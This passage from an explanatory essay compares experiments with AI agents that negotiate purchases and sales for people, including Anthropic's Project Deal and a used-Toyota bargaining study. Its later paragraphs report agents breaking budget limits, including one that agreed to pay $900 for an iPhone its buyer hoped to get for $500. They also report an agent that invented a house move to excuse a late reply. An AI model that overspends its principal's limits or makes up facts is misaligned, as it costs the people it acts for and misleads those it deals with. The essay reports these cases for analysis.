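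Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus results. Even if that share of people in general did, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about one time in six.

People may also have noticed the prices and cared more about something else. The survey showed them the results of all four runs, although it didn't say which model had acted for them. In the real run, the average participant sold about 2.7 items and bought about as many. At that rate, having Haiku as an agent would cost someone about $14, not counting missed deals. Joan might accept that loss if her purchases included a bicycle she wanted. One participant, Mark, told the interviewer that he was trading with coworkers and it was "important to be thought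 of as nice and not a haggler", so an agent that sold his things cheaply might have served him well.

An ordinary user whose agent sells a ruby for $35 cannot know that another agent would have got $65, as happened in Project Deal, so she may be satisfied with a poor result. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings could miss this kind of loss for years. It could instead rerun some negotiations in simulation with a different agent and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. It would still need surveys to learn what prices don't show, such as whether Mark's colleagues thought well of him or whether someone had wanted a second snowboard.

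### Instructions, personal traits and errors

Participants' instructions about how to bargain made little difference in Project Deal. People who asked for aggressive negotiation were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and they didn't pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in the interview.

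In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by contrast, who wrote the instructions mattered a great deal. Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. The seller could always trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Everyone had the same goal, because bonuses rose with the surplus their agents earned. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked.

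The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Participants' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. The researchers found that people differed predictably in "machine fluency", their term for skill at getting an agent to pursue one's goals. Using a better model made little difference, which also conflicts with Project Deal.

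One possible explanation is that Project Deal's participants didn't write their own instructions. Claude asked them all similar questions, which may have helped those who would have written poor instructions. If so, an interview before the negotiation makes the outcome depend less on a person's skill with AI. No experiment has tested this directly, and Project Deal examined only whether people asked for aggressive bargaining.

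Joan might pay more, however, because in the interview she truthfully told her agent the most she would spend. One agent in Project Deal announced in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents with large budgets settled too early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products.

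Their agents made three other kinds of mistake. Some broke firm limits, with buyers going over budget and sellers accepting less than an item had cost them. Some buyers offered more than the retail price, and some negotiations kept repeating themselves without reaching a deal. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had hoped to spend $500. Project Deal's agents also made things up. During a long exchange about a day out with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been moving house. The people and the dog met anyway, but an invented detail about a car's condition could do real harm.

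Newer and stronger models seem to make fewer purely arithmetic errors. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models have software check the profit before an agent can agree to a contract. This check works because the company knows its costs. A spending cap would likewise have prevented the purchase of the $900 phone, but neither safeguard would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, because nothing was wrong with its price.
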